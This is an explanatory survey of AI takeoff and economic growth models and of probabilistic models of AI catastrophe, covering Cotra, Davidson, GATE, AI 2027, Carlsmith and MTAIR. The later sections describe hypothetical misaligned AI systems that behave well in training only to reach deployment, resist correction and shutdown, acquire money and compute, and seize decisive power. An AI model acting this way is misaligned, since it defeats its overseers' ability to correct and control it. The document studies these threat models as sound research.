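# AI Takeoff and Growth Models as Sources of Scenarios

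## What growth and takeoff models produce, and what a story adds

Growth and takeoff models are sets of equations that describe how computing power, automation and economic output reinforce one another as artificial intelligence improves. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of human work to matching and then far exceeding people. Researchers use the models to estimate how long that period might last and how it might affect the world economy. Well-known examples are the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023, the model in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), and the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in December 2025.

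Some writers use growth and takeoff models to build scenarios, which are detailed stories about how the coming years might go. Both models and scenarios run forward year by year from the present, but they have little else in common.

### One run of a model

The user of a model picks a value for every parameter, meaning every fixed number in the equations. A computer then calculates the value of each variable at each date. Modellers call this simulated future a trajectory, or run. A run cut down to four dates and three variables might look like this, with numbers invented for illustration.

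| Year | Effective compute (2027 = 1) | Share of tasks automated | Growth of the world economy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2029 | 64 | 30% | 5% |
| 2031 | 4,096 | 50% | 12% |
| 2033 | 262,144 | 70% | 32% |

A real run also produces a table, but with many more rows and columns. GATE also tracks consumption, the size of the largest training run and the split of investment between chips, research and ordinary capital.

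The last row passes the usual threshold for explosive growth, which is 30 percent annual growth in gross world product, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. The world economy takes about 23 years to double at 3 percent growth and two and a half years at 32 percent.

### How one row leads to the next

Most of these models centre on a loop, with an equation for each link. In the loop that Epoch AI describes in its documentation for GATE, investment pays for the computation that trains and runs better AI systems, those systems take over tasks that people do now, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more computation.

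Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

$$C = Q \times S$$

Here $Q$ is physical computing power, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and $S$ is the value of each operation relative to the start of the simulation, when $S = 1$. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. *GATE* cites studies from 2020 to 2024 in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months. If physical computing power grows fourfold in a year while algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute grows eightfold, which is the rate used in the second column of the invented table. After six years at that rate, effective compute has grown by more than five orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

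A production function turns inputs into output. The one in GATE is of a standard type:

$$Y = A\,T^{1-\alpha-\mu}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu}$$

$Y$ is gross world product, $T$ is the combined work of people and AI systems, $K$ is the stock of buildings and machines, and $F$ is inputs in fixed supply, such as land. $A$ is productivity from all other sources. The exponents on $T$, $K$ and $F$ add up to one, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. Doubling only one raises output by less. If the exponent on $T$ is 0.6, for example, doubling $T$ alone raises output by about 52 percent.

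The quantity $T$ hides an assumption that matters a great deal for the growth column. Tasks complement one another when more of one is of little use without more of the others. A hospital that can make a thousand times as many diagnoses, with the same number of surgeons, will not cure a thousand times as many patients. Simplified from GATE's version, the formula is

$$T = \left(f\,a^{\rho} + (1-f)\,h^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

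where $f$ is the share of tasks that AI performs, $a$ is the amount of each of those tasks, $h$ is the amount of each task left to people, and $\rho$ is a negative number that fixes how badly the tasks need one another. Take $f = 0.5$ and $\rho = -1$, and start with one unit of everything. If AI systems then do a thousand units of each of their tasks, $T$ merely doubles. If they do a million, $T$ is still about 2. It reaches 4 if the workers whose tasks AI took over all move to the remaining tasks and double the number of people there. Economists call this limit a bottleneck, or a Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. It explains how an economy can automate half its work and still grow at a rate that people would recognise.

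Chips and algorithms improve because somebody pays for research, and a further equation describes how much improvement the money buys. GATE adapts one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\text{growth rate of } S = \theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I^{\lambda}$$

$I$ is spending on research and $\theta$ sets the overall pace. When $\phi$ is positive, every advance makes the next one harder, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. If $\phi$ equals $\lambda$, developers who double the efficiency of their algorithms must then spend twice as much on research to keep improving at the same rate. Growth that depends on this kind of research is called semi-endogenous. In an ordinary economy, slow growth in the supply of researchers limits progress. AI can loosen this constraint by enlarging the economy that pays for research, or by doing the research itself. Whether takeoff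 speeds up or fades then depends largely on whether the available research effort grows faster than the required effort.

An endogenous variable is one that the model calculates, such as the share of tasks automated in GATE, investment, or gross world product. An exogenous variable is one that the user supplies. GATE takes the growth of the human workforce as given and holds productivity from sources other than AI constant. Nothing inside a model run can explain an exogenous quantity, so if a story needs an explanation, the writer has to invent one.

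Nobody knows the right values for parameters such as $\rho$ and $\phi$, so modellers often use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each parameter at random from a stated range, runs the model, and repeats this perhaps thousands of times. They can then report, for example, the date by which half of the runs reach full automation. These results can mislead someone who wants to tell a story in two ways. The spread covers only uncertainty about the parameters, so if an equation has the wrong form, every run shares the error. Also, the median line on a chart joins the middle values at each date, which may come from different runs, so the line need not match any future the model generated.

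### Forecasts and conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is a claim about what follows if certain assumptions hold, and it can be sound even when those assumptions turn out to be false. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts and warns that they are not its own forecasts of the future. It also considers the model's numbers much less reliable than its broad patterns. A writer who takes the growth rate for 2031 from a GATE run and presents it as Epoch AI's view is therefore mistaking a conditional forecast for a prediction and relying on the less reliable part of the results.

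Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in story form about the arrival of superhuman AI, as a forecast, with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. The story was based on 2027 because they then considered it the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of work about as well as people), although their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought AI could plausibly improve up to about five times slower or faster than the story describes for 2027.

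Some columns of a run deserve more trust than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, rated the signals that forecasters rely on by how consistent and independent the evidence for them is. It gave trends in computing power a high rating, and gave predictions of specific dates and forecasts of economic impact low ones. In the invented table, the physical part of the effective compute column would therefore have the strongest evidence behind it, and the growth column, which gives a story most of its drama, would have the weakest.

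### What the table lacks

*Learning about the future through scenarios*, by the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, defines a scenario as a story that connects the present to a future condition through plausible causes and effects, including the key decisions and events along the way. It classes the output of computer models as projections, which can give a scenario direction but are not scenarios themselves.

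The step from 2029 to 2031 in the invented table shows why. Effective compute rises 64-fold, so somebody must have ordered the chips, found the electricity and persuaded a board or a parliament that the expense was worth it. The table leaves out who did this, which country has the datacentres and whether the neighbours tried to stop them. One fifth of all the tasks in the economy also passes from people to machines in those two years, with no record of whether workers went on strike. A story needs actors, places, conflicts, decisions and the reasons for those decisions.

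The closest thing GATE has to a decision-maker is a single benevolent planner, who divides world output between consumption and investment for the good of a typical household. This is a reasonable way to avoid guessing how AI markets will work, but with only one planner, the model can't show conflict between decision-makers.

An episode from *AI 2027* shows what a writer can add to a model's output. In early 2026 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is making algorithmic progress 50 percent faster than it would without its AI assistants. A takeoff model could produce that number. *AI 2027* then considers who else would want the assistants, and estimates that China could speed up its own research by nearly 50 percent if it stole them. OpenBrain's executives start to worry about security. By the middle of the year Chinese intelligence officers believe that they can probably steal a system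 only once, and their leaders must choose between taking the current one and waiting for a better one behind stronger defences. The scenario also lists key metrics for 2026, including $1 trillion of global capital spending on AI and 38 gigawatts of power, but a reader could not work out the Chinese dilemma from them.

A writer must also decide how much time passes between the columns. "Share of tasks automated" might mean the tasks that AI can do or the tasks that it actually does in offices and factories. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a capability exists from the date when firms put it into widespread use, and both from the date when society measurably changes. The gaps between these dates can be long or short. Productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within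 two months. A model represents these gaps with an assumption about deployment, which a story has to depict through managers, regulators, contracts and delays.

### Two routes from model to story

A writer can start with an existing model run and narrate it. The quantities are consistent because one set of equations produced them all, and the writer may find a combination that nobody would have thought to invent. Planners in other fields have worked this way. *A “Scope, Simulation and Story” approach to identify future spatial development scenarios* used a simulation of land use in the Swiss canton of Zurich to shape scenarios for 2050, whereas simulations are usually used only to evaluate existing scenarios. *Multi-actor, multi-impact scenario discovery of consequential narrative storylines for human-natural systems planning* starts from large collections of runs, on the grounds that a handful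 of scenarios fixed in advance can miss extremes and overlook some of the people affected. The drawback of starting with a run is that whatever the model leaves out is also missing from the plot. If the equations don't include governments, the writer has to add them to a future that was calculated without any and explain why they changed nothing.

The alternative is to write the story first and use a model to keep the quantities consistent. Environmental researchers call this kind of procedure "story and simulation". The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) describes it as a process in which a team writes a storyline and then matches the assumptions of existing models to it. For example, a draft might have effective compute growing a thousandfold in two years. If the model has it growing eightfold a year, it would grow only 64-fold, so the writer must account for another factor of about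 16, perhaps with a burst of government spending or a breakthrough in algorithms, or slow the plot down.

A check like this catches contradictions, but it is weak evidence that the story is likely, because a model with dozens of adjustable parameters can usually reproduce a story its user already has in mind.

*AI 2027* is closer to this second way of working. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the whole draft and wrote it again. About 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a situation in assigned roles, informed the plot. For the numbers, they drew on independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue from the forecasting company FutureSearch.

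The numbers may change whichever end the writer starts from. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder, AI that can replace all the human programmers of a leading AI company, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A modeller can enter new parameters and run the model again, but revising a story takes much longer. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, worked on a set of AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and had to keep revising them as AI changed.

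Sarma and colleagues discuss both Davidson's model and *AI 2027* as scenario analysis, and credit the model with giving "quantitative structure" to scenarios of slow and fast takeoff. They think narrative methods may be especially useful for considering breaks from trend, which extrapolation cannot foresee. They advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and to ask forecasters conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment policy. Their review surveys opinions and methods more than it tests them. Language models drafted most of the text, which the human researchers checked and revised, and they do not claim that the review is systematic.

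It does record a dispute that applies to every scenario with a detailed plot. Supporters say that spelling out the intermediate steps forces critics to name the one they find implausible. Sceptics reply, correctly, that a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. If a story has ten steps, and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 35 percent chance of coming true. Supporters can accept that figure and still value the exercise, because a planner who has thought through the first four steps is better prepared even if the fifth never happens.

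## 2020–2021: the first AI trajectories from compute estimates and growth theory

Today's takeoff models build on two reports by researchers at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation. To help it choose which causes to fund, the foundation wanted a rough date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers might be able to afford the computation to train such a system. A year later Tom Davidson examined how advanced AI might affect economic growth.

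### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and in what year a developer could afford that much. Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and tried to estimate the computation that had gone into producing a brain.

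The amount of computation behind an adult's abilities depends enormously on whether one counts only that person's lifetime or also evolution. On Cotra's central estimate, a brain performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, and a person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. That makes $10^{24}$ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. But a baby's brain is a product of evolution. If $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm ($10^4$ FLOP per second), then they performed $10^{41}$ FLOP over the $10^{16}$ seconds since the first neurons.

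Cotra doubted both figures and put most weight on three hypotheses about a neural network somewhat larger than a brain. For these the formula is

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. $P$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples the model needs. $H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word and might be years for learning a profession.

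Cotra's central values were $F = 10^{16}$, $P = 3 \times 10^{14}$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, with $K$ at about 1,700. With a horizon of one year, the product is about $2 \times 10^{38}$. With a horizon of 32 seconds it is a million times smaller. (Cotra worked with ranges, so the medians in the table differ somewhat from these products.)

Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, which suggests a long horizon. But human trainers can reward a good step long before its results appear, and many long tasks break down into short ones.

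| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Large neural network, seconds to minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Large neural network, minutes to days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
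| Long horizon | Large neural network, weeks to years | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by about a thousand, largely because AI systems need far more examples than people do. She then lowered the probability of any requirement below $10^{27}$ FLOP, since companies could already afford training runs in that range and would presumably have trained a transformative model if so little compute were enough.

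The weights are judgements, and Cotra presented them as such. She labelled the report a work in progress and asked people not to share its key graphs without the rest of the report.

### From FLOP to a date

Cotra converted the FLOP estimates into years by projecting three trends, which Epoch AI summarised in 2022. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years.

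A rough calculation shows how these lead to a date around 2050. In 2020 a dollar bought at best about $10^{17}$ FLOP. After thirty years of falling prices it would buy about 4,000 times as much, so $200 billion, roughly 1 percent of American GDP in 2020, would buy a training run of $8 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. If algorithms had also become a thousand times more efficient, that run would be equivalent to $8 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, a little above the medium-horizon median. The three hypotheses that require less compute have 35 percent of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon hypothesis's weight adds another 15 percent, for a total probability of about 50 percent.

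Cotra's full calculation gave a probability of about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with later data, using an analysis by John Crox based on Epoch AI's figures. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation. But effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected about 3.6-fold, mostly because algorithmic efficiency had tripled each year and she had assumed it would improve by about 30 percent a year. She said she had spent the least time on this component. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress on a transformative task because researchers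 couldn't optimise for it directly.

The structure of the forecast held up rather well, but one bad parameter made its date wrong by perhaps twenty years. In an earlier critique that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Marius Hobbhahn had pointed out that Cotra used single values instead of ranges for such rates, which made the final spread of dates too narrow.

The projection is also limited as a source of scenarios because all three trends are exogenous. In the projection, nearly transformative AI doesn't raise the budget for the next training run or speed up research on algorithms, and the world economy grows at its usual rate until transformative AI arrives.

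### Why automated labour could speed up growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson tested whether economics ruled out Cotra's dates for transformative AI. Cotra's benchmark for transformative AI was world economic growth of 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate. If economists had good reason to expect growth to stay at 3 percent until 2100, her forecast had to be wrong.

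History supports two conflicting extrapolations. American output per person has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, without speeding up. Yet the growth rate of gross world product took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. A simple curve fitted to the data since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047.

Davidson explains both patterns by whether inputs are accumulable, meaning that more output leads to more of them. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce in new machines. Until about 1880 labour was too, because more food allowed the population to grow. More people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. Then families in rich countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output now raised incomes but not the population, and growth stopped accelerating.

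With labour fixed, investment has diminishing returns. Davidson gives the example of an economy that keeps making laptops. The first ones make workers more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use the next one. If AI can do the work, the economy can also build more AI to use the extra laptops.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. An economy produces 100 a year from a stock of equipment worth 400. It invests a fifth of its output, and nothing wears out, so the stock grows by 5 percent in the first year. Output follows a simplified version of the production function used in GATE:

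$$Y = A\,K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$$

Each cell shows yearly output, with the growth rate of the stock in brackets. In the "human labour" column, $L$ and $A$ stay fixed. In the other two columns, AI systems do all the labour and are part of the stock, so doubling the stock doubles both $K$ and $L$. The last column also includes research, which raises productivity $A$ by 25 percent each time the stock doubles.

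| Stock | Human labour | AI labour | AI labour and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
| 800 | 132 (3.3%) | 200 (5%) | 250 (6.3%) |
| 1,600 | 174 (2.2%) | 400 (5%) | 625 (7.8%) |
| 3,200 | 230 (1.4%) | 800 (5%) | 1,563 (9.8%) |

With human labour, each doubling of the capital stock adds less to output, so growth fades. In real economies, better technology has kept growth going, but people have to invent that technology, and their number doesn't rise with investment. AI labour keeps growth from fading but doesn't make it accelerate.

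Acceleration comes from research, because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. Doubling the factories and their workers doubles output even with the same designs, so if the designs also improve, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale. In the last column, the first doubling of the stock takes about 12 years, and each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. Growth in output passes 30 percent a year after a little under 50 years.

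The example assumes that AI can do everything, but Davidson's argument requires less. In many growth models it is enough that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large amount, can replace any worker. But in a 2017 model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and growth stays faster only if automation keeps spreading. Davidson concluded that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across production, research and the adoption of new technology.

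### The objections Davidson considered

Some of the objections to 30 percent annual growth are weak. Growth of 3 percent would have sounded as absurd in 1400 as 30 percent does now, so it is a weak objection that China never sustained more than 10 percent, even while catching up with richer countries. The models also account for ideas getting harder to find, and with realistic parameters the growing supply of AI researchers outweighs that effect.

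Critics also object that output in these models becomes infinite in a finite time. In the invented example, this happens after about 62 years, because the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Davidson replied that every model applies only within some range, and that this one would fail at physical limits long before output became infinite. His reply is fair, but it doesn't establish how soon the model would fail.

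Davidson found the evidence from current data more troubling. The economist William Nordhaus had run seven tests for early signs of explosive growth in American statistics. Five gave evidence against it, and the other two showed changes so slow that explosive growth would arrive only around 2100. Davidson therefore lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed it for the second half of the century.

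Bottlenecks are the most serious problem. A single essential task could be one if AI cannot do it, or if people insist on having a human do it, as with care work. Regulation, mining, slow physical experiments and the time people need to adjust might also keep growth below 30 percent. Davidson answered that the incentives to remove such obstacles would be huge, and that only one country would need to do so. He thought it less than 50 percent likely that a bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth, but admitted he had spent very little time on the question. His forecast is therefore weakest on regulation and public resistance, the topics a scenario writer would most want to know about.

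Economists who had answered a survey on growth to 2100 were far more sceptical of rapid growth. All saw at least a 90 percent chance that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average. But nobody had asked them about advanced AI or shown them the long record of accelerating growth.

Davidson concluded that the probability of explosive growth this century was above 10 percent. He multiplied a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than one third that growth would then explode. Elsewhere in the report, he put the probability of explosive growth at about 30 percent. Without such AI, he expected economic growth to slow as growth in the population, and therefore in the number of researchers, slowed.

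### A story with few numbers

In August 2021, two months after Davidson's report, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of 2022 to 2026. He wrote it one year at a time, much as he and his colleagues later wrote *AI 2027*. He argued that most stories are written backwards from a chosen ending, whereas real events unfold forwards.

He borrowed a few numbers from Cotra. In the entry for 2025, a model that would have cost a billion dollars to train in 2020 costs ten million. He got this figure by speeding up her forecasts for computing costs and algorithms by about half. Nearly everything else came from his own judgement. He admitted at the time that he had to "make a bunch of stuff up", and later told Clara Collier, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), that he had reasoned from the technology of the day to the obvious next step.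 A model that predicts text well can become a chatbot. A chatbot can write notes to itself to reach better answers, and several models can check one another's work.

In the interview, Kokotajlo and Collier credit his story with predicting the hype and revenue of 2023, the later shift towards letting models run longer before they answer, and the arrival of useful AI assistants in 2026. He also predicted the American fight with China over chips, but he expected it in 2024 and it began in 2022. He wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, and he exaggerated AI propaganda, which in his story splits the internet into rival ideological territories by 2026.

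The good marks should be treated with some caution, because Kokotajlo graded himself and had not attached probabilities to individual events. Still, he predicted the next steps in AI technology more accurately than he predicted politics and factories.

Kokotajlo's introduction quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asking for a trajectory with world GDP for every year up to an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo supplied no such figures. He wrote that any effect of AI on growth would be too small to detect in 2024, and that growth would still not have accelerated in 2026.

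Nobody could have calculated the missing column from the two reports either, because neither covered the years when AI does some of the work and helps fund its own improvement. Cotra's projection stopped when transformative AI became affordable, and Davidson's argument started from AI that could already replace workers. Davidson filled that gap in 2023 with the Full Takeoff Model, which reused Cotra's anchors.

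## 2021–2022: maps and causal models of the argument for AI catastrophe

Cotra and Davidson estimated when AI might transform the world and how fast the economy might then grow. Their reports did not estimate how likely people were to lose control of AI. The researchers who took up that question built models from claims and probabilities, instead of the quantities and growth rates used in growth models.

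The approach borrows from engineering. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees, a method the nuclear industry has long applied to accidents. The analyst starts from a disaster and works back to its possible causes, noting where several must occur together and where one is enough.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, set out the case for worry in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) as a chain of six premises about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and can work out what they would gain from having power over people.

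Power helps with almost any goal, so a system with a goal its developers didn't intend might try to get money and computing power, or stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread and isn't cleverer than the people cleaning it up.

He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The second column lists these probabilities, and the other two columns follow from them.

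| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Probability of everything so far | Probability that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 31% |
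| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% | 7% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The product is the estimate for which the paper is known:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

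Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He also invited readers to put in their own numbers. A reader who is certain that developers will be able to build APS systems can replace the 65 percent with 100, which raises the original result to about 8 percent.

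His reasons for doubt are as useful as the figures. Companies might not need APS systems if collections of specialised programs can do the same work. Ordinary testing might expose most dangerous systems before release unless they hide their goals, which he thought only systems with a particular pattern of incentives would do. Early accidents might frighten people into taking more care. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control.

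On Carlsmith's original numbers, the last column includes about an 8 percent chance that AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage and people then keep control. Discussions of the 5 percent chance of catastrophe tend to omit this outcome, though it is more likely and could give a scenario writer at least as much material.

All of these figures are uncertain. When Carlsmith entered low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability is the wrong format for this kind of uncertainty, because it mixes evidence with ignorance. Suppose two experts both put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. One is 25 percent certain that it will happen and 75 percent certain that it won't. The other is 0.1 percent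 certain that it will and 0.3 percent certain that it won't, and assigns the remaining 99.6 percent to not knowing. A government should probably treat their advice differently, but it couldn't see the difference from the 25 percent figure alone.

### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

The best-known objection to Carlsmith's method is that it commits what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. Anyone can make any prediction look reassuringly unlikely by breaking it into enough steps, giving each a modest probability, and multiplying the probabilities.

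Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one takes the earlier steps as given, but people find this hard to do. Suppose that disaster requires four steps, and that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each step has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Anyone who considers a step in isolation will give it 50 percent, and four of those multiply to 6 percent. But once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, so the probability of the second step is 82 percent, the third 89 and the fourth 90. Multiplying these by the first step's 50 percent gives the correct answer of 33 percent, more than five times as high.

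Carlsmith raises this problem himself, along with two others. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the product. A catastrophe can also happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product is, strictly speaking, a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. For example, someone might build APS systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

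He replies that using fewer steps has its own bias, because a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and some events do have many preconditions. He also tried a version with only three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is weak evidence, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

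Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, also used three steps and reached 77 percent. He suspected that even this was too low, partly because of the multiple stage fallacy. But he attributed the gap between Carlsmith's 5 percent and his own 77 percent mainly to disagreement about AI itself, which seems right. The multiple stage objection is a good reason to think Carlsmith's first estimate was too low, but it can't establish by how much.

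Risk modellers still debate a version of this. Critics suggest asking experts directly for the total risk instead of building it up from parts. Jakub Krys, who models AI risk at the French non-profit SaferAI, answers that experts in its workshops preferred narrow questions. Their preference doesn't show that they answer narrow questions more accurately.

### A map with more than one route

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) mapped many routes to disaster, whereas a chain has only one. It expanded an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the debate's cruxes, the disagreements on which people's conclusions depend. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), a series of eight posts, presents the expanded map, and *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke and colleagues, 2022) summarises the work.

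Each node on the map stands for a hypothesis, a disputed question, a programme of safety research or an outcome. An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first should change the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, how quickly evolution produced human intelligence may be evidence about how quickly AI will improve, but it won't make AI improve faster.

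A map like this becomes a Bayesian network once every node has a table of probabilities, one for each combination of answers at the nodes that point to it (its parents). The probability of a complete set of answers is then

$$P(X_1, \ldots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i)$$

This extends Carlsmith's multiplication to allow branches, so a user can add up the probabilities of several routes to the same outcome. The arrows may never form a loop, which matters a lot for scenarios because most growth models are built around a loop between investment, AI and output. To represent feedback, a modeller has to make a new copy of the nodes for each period.

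*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (Cottier, Eth and Martin, 2021) describes the last part of the map. In one path through it, AI improves very quickly, leaving little time to notice and repair faults. Safety research has also failed to make the most advanced system corrigible, so it resists correction. It may have behaved well in training only in order to reach deployment. People therefore can't correct course as they go, and nobody managed to align the system in advance, so it is misaligned.

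The project that owns the system is far ahead of its rivals. If governments and other AI systems fail to hold the system back, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all opposition. The system seeks influence because that serves its goals, so it uses the advantage, and the path ends in catastrophe.

One node on this path compares a project's lead with the time it would need to produce more than half of gross world product, which the team counts as an economic takeover. In an invented example, a project that starts at 1 percent of the world economy and doubles every two months, while the rest of the economy doesn't grow, needs a little over 13 months. If its closest rival is two years behind, it wins without a fight. Cottier and his co-authors treat this as an upper limit on the advantage required, since Napoleon built his great army while conquering Europe,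 not beforehand.

Changing one answer sends the story elsewhere. If rivals keep up, nobody gains a decisive advantage, and three other bad endings remain:

- Many AI systems pursue crude substitutes for what people want, and civilisation slowly goes off course.
- Misaligned systems that seek influence take power from people together.
- The AI systems do as their owners ask, but competition between the owners destroys most of what they value.

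The first two require society to depend on AI, because otherwise people could switch the systems off and recover. Cottier and colleagues concede that the divisions are too sharp. The map also omits recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which only some AI systems are aligned, both of which a novelist might well want.

### How a disagreement becomes an input

*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (Manheim, 2021) proposed treating unresolved disputes between experts as uncertainty, whether they disagree about a number, such as the probability of superintelligence by 2030, or about how the world works, such as whether AI will be aligned by default. The team would ask experts for a probability and their confidence in it, then run a Monte Carlo simulation.

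Suppose a user gives 60 percent weight to the view that alignment is easy, with a 10 percent risk of failure, and 40 percent weight to the view that it is hard, with a 70 percent risk. Six in ten runs would use the low risk and four would use the high one. The average risk is 34 percent, which matches neither view, so the separate runs are more informative than the average. Manheim also wanted to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-range forecasts and the chance that the map itself is wrong.

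Before asking experts for numbers, the team wanted to check whether they meant the same things by the same words. It designed an exercise in which experts sort cards with AI safety terms into piles and explain their choices. As of 2021, the team had tried this only on its own members. MTAIR therefore mainly produced the map and software that could accept probabilities, not an agreed estimate of the risk.

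### Networks from texts and risks in dollars

Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, estimates that building each model by hand with MTAIR's approach took 200 to 400 hours of expert work. Meyer's thesis presents software in which a language model reads a text, arranges its claims by cause and effect, and then adds probabilities to make a Bayesian network. Meyer demonstrates the software mainly on Carlsmith's paper.

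To test how well this works, two people independently extracted networks from the same texts. *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, reports that they agreed on about 85 percent of the main causal links, but that their probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.6. The software's probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70 percent of cases, but even errors of that size can compound when probabilities are multiplied. If all six of Carlsmith's probabilities were 0.15 lower, the result would be 0.8 percent instead of 5, and if they were all 0.15 higher, it would be 18 percent.

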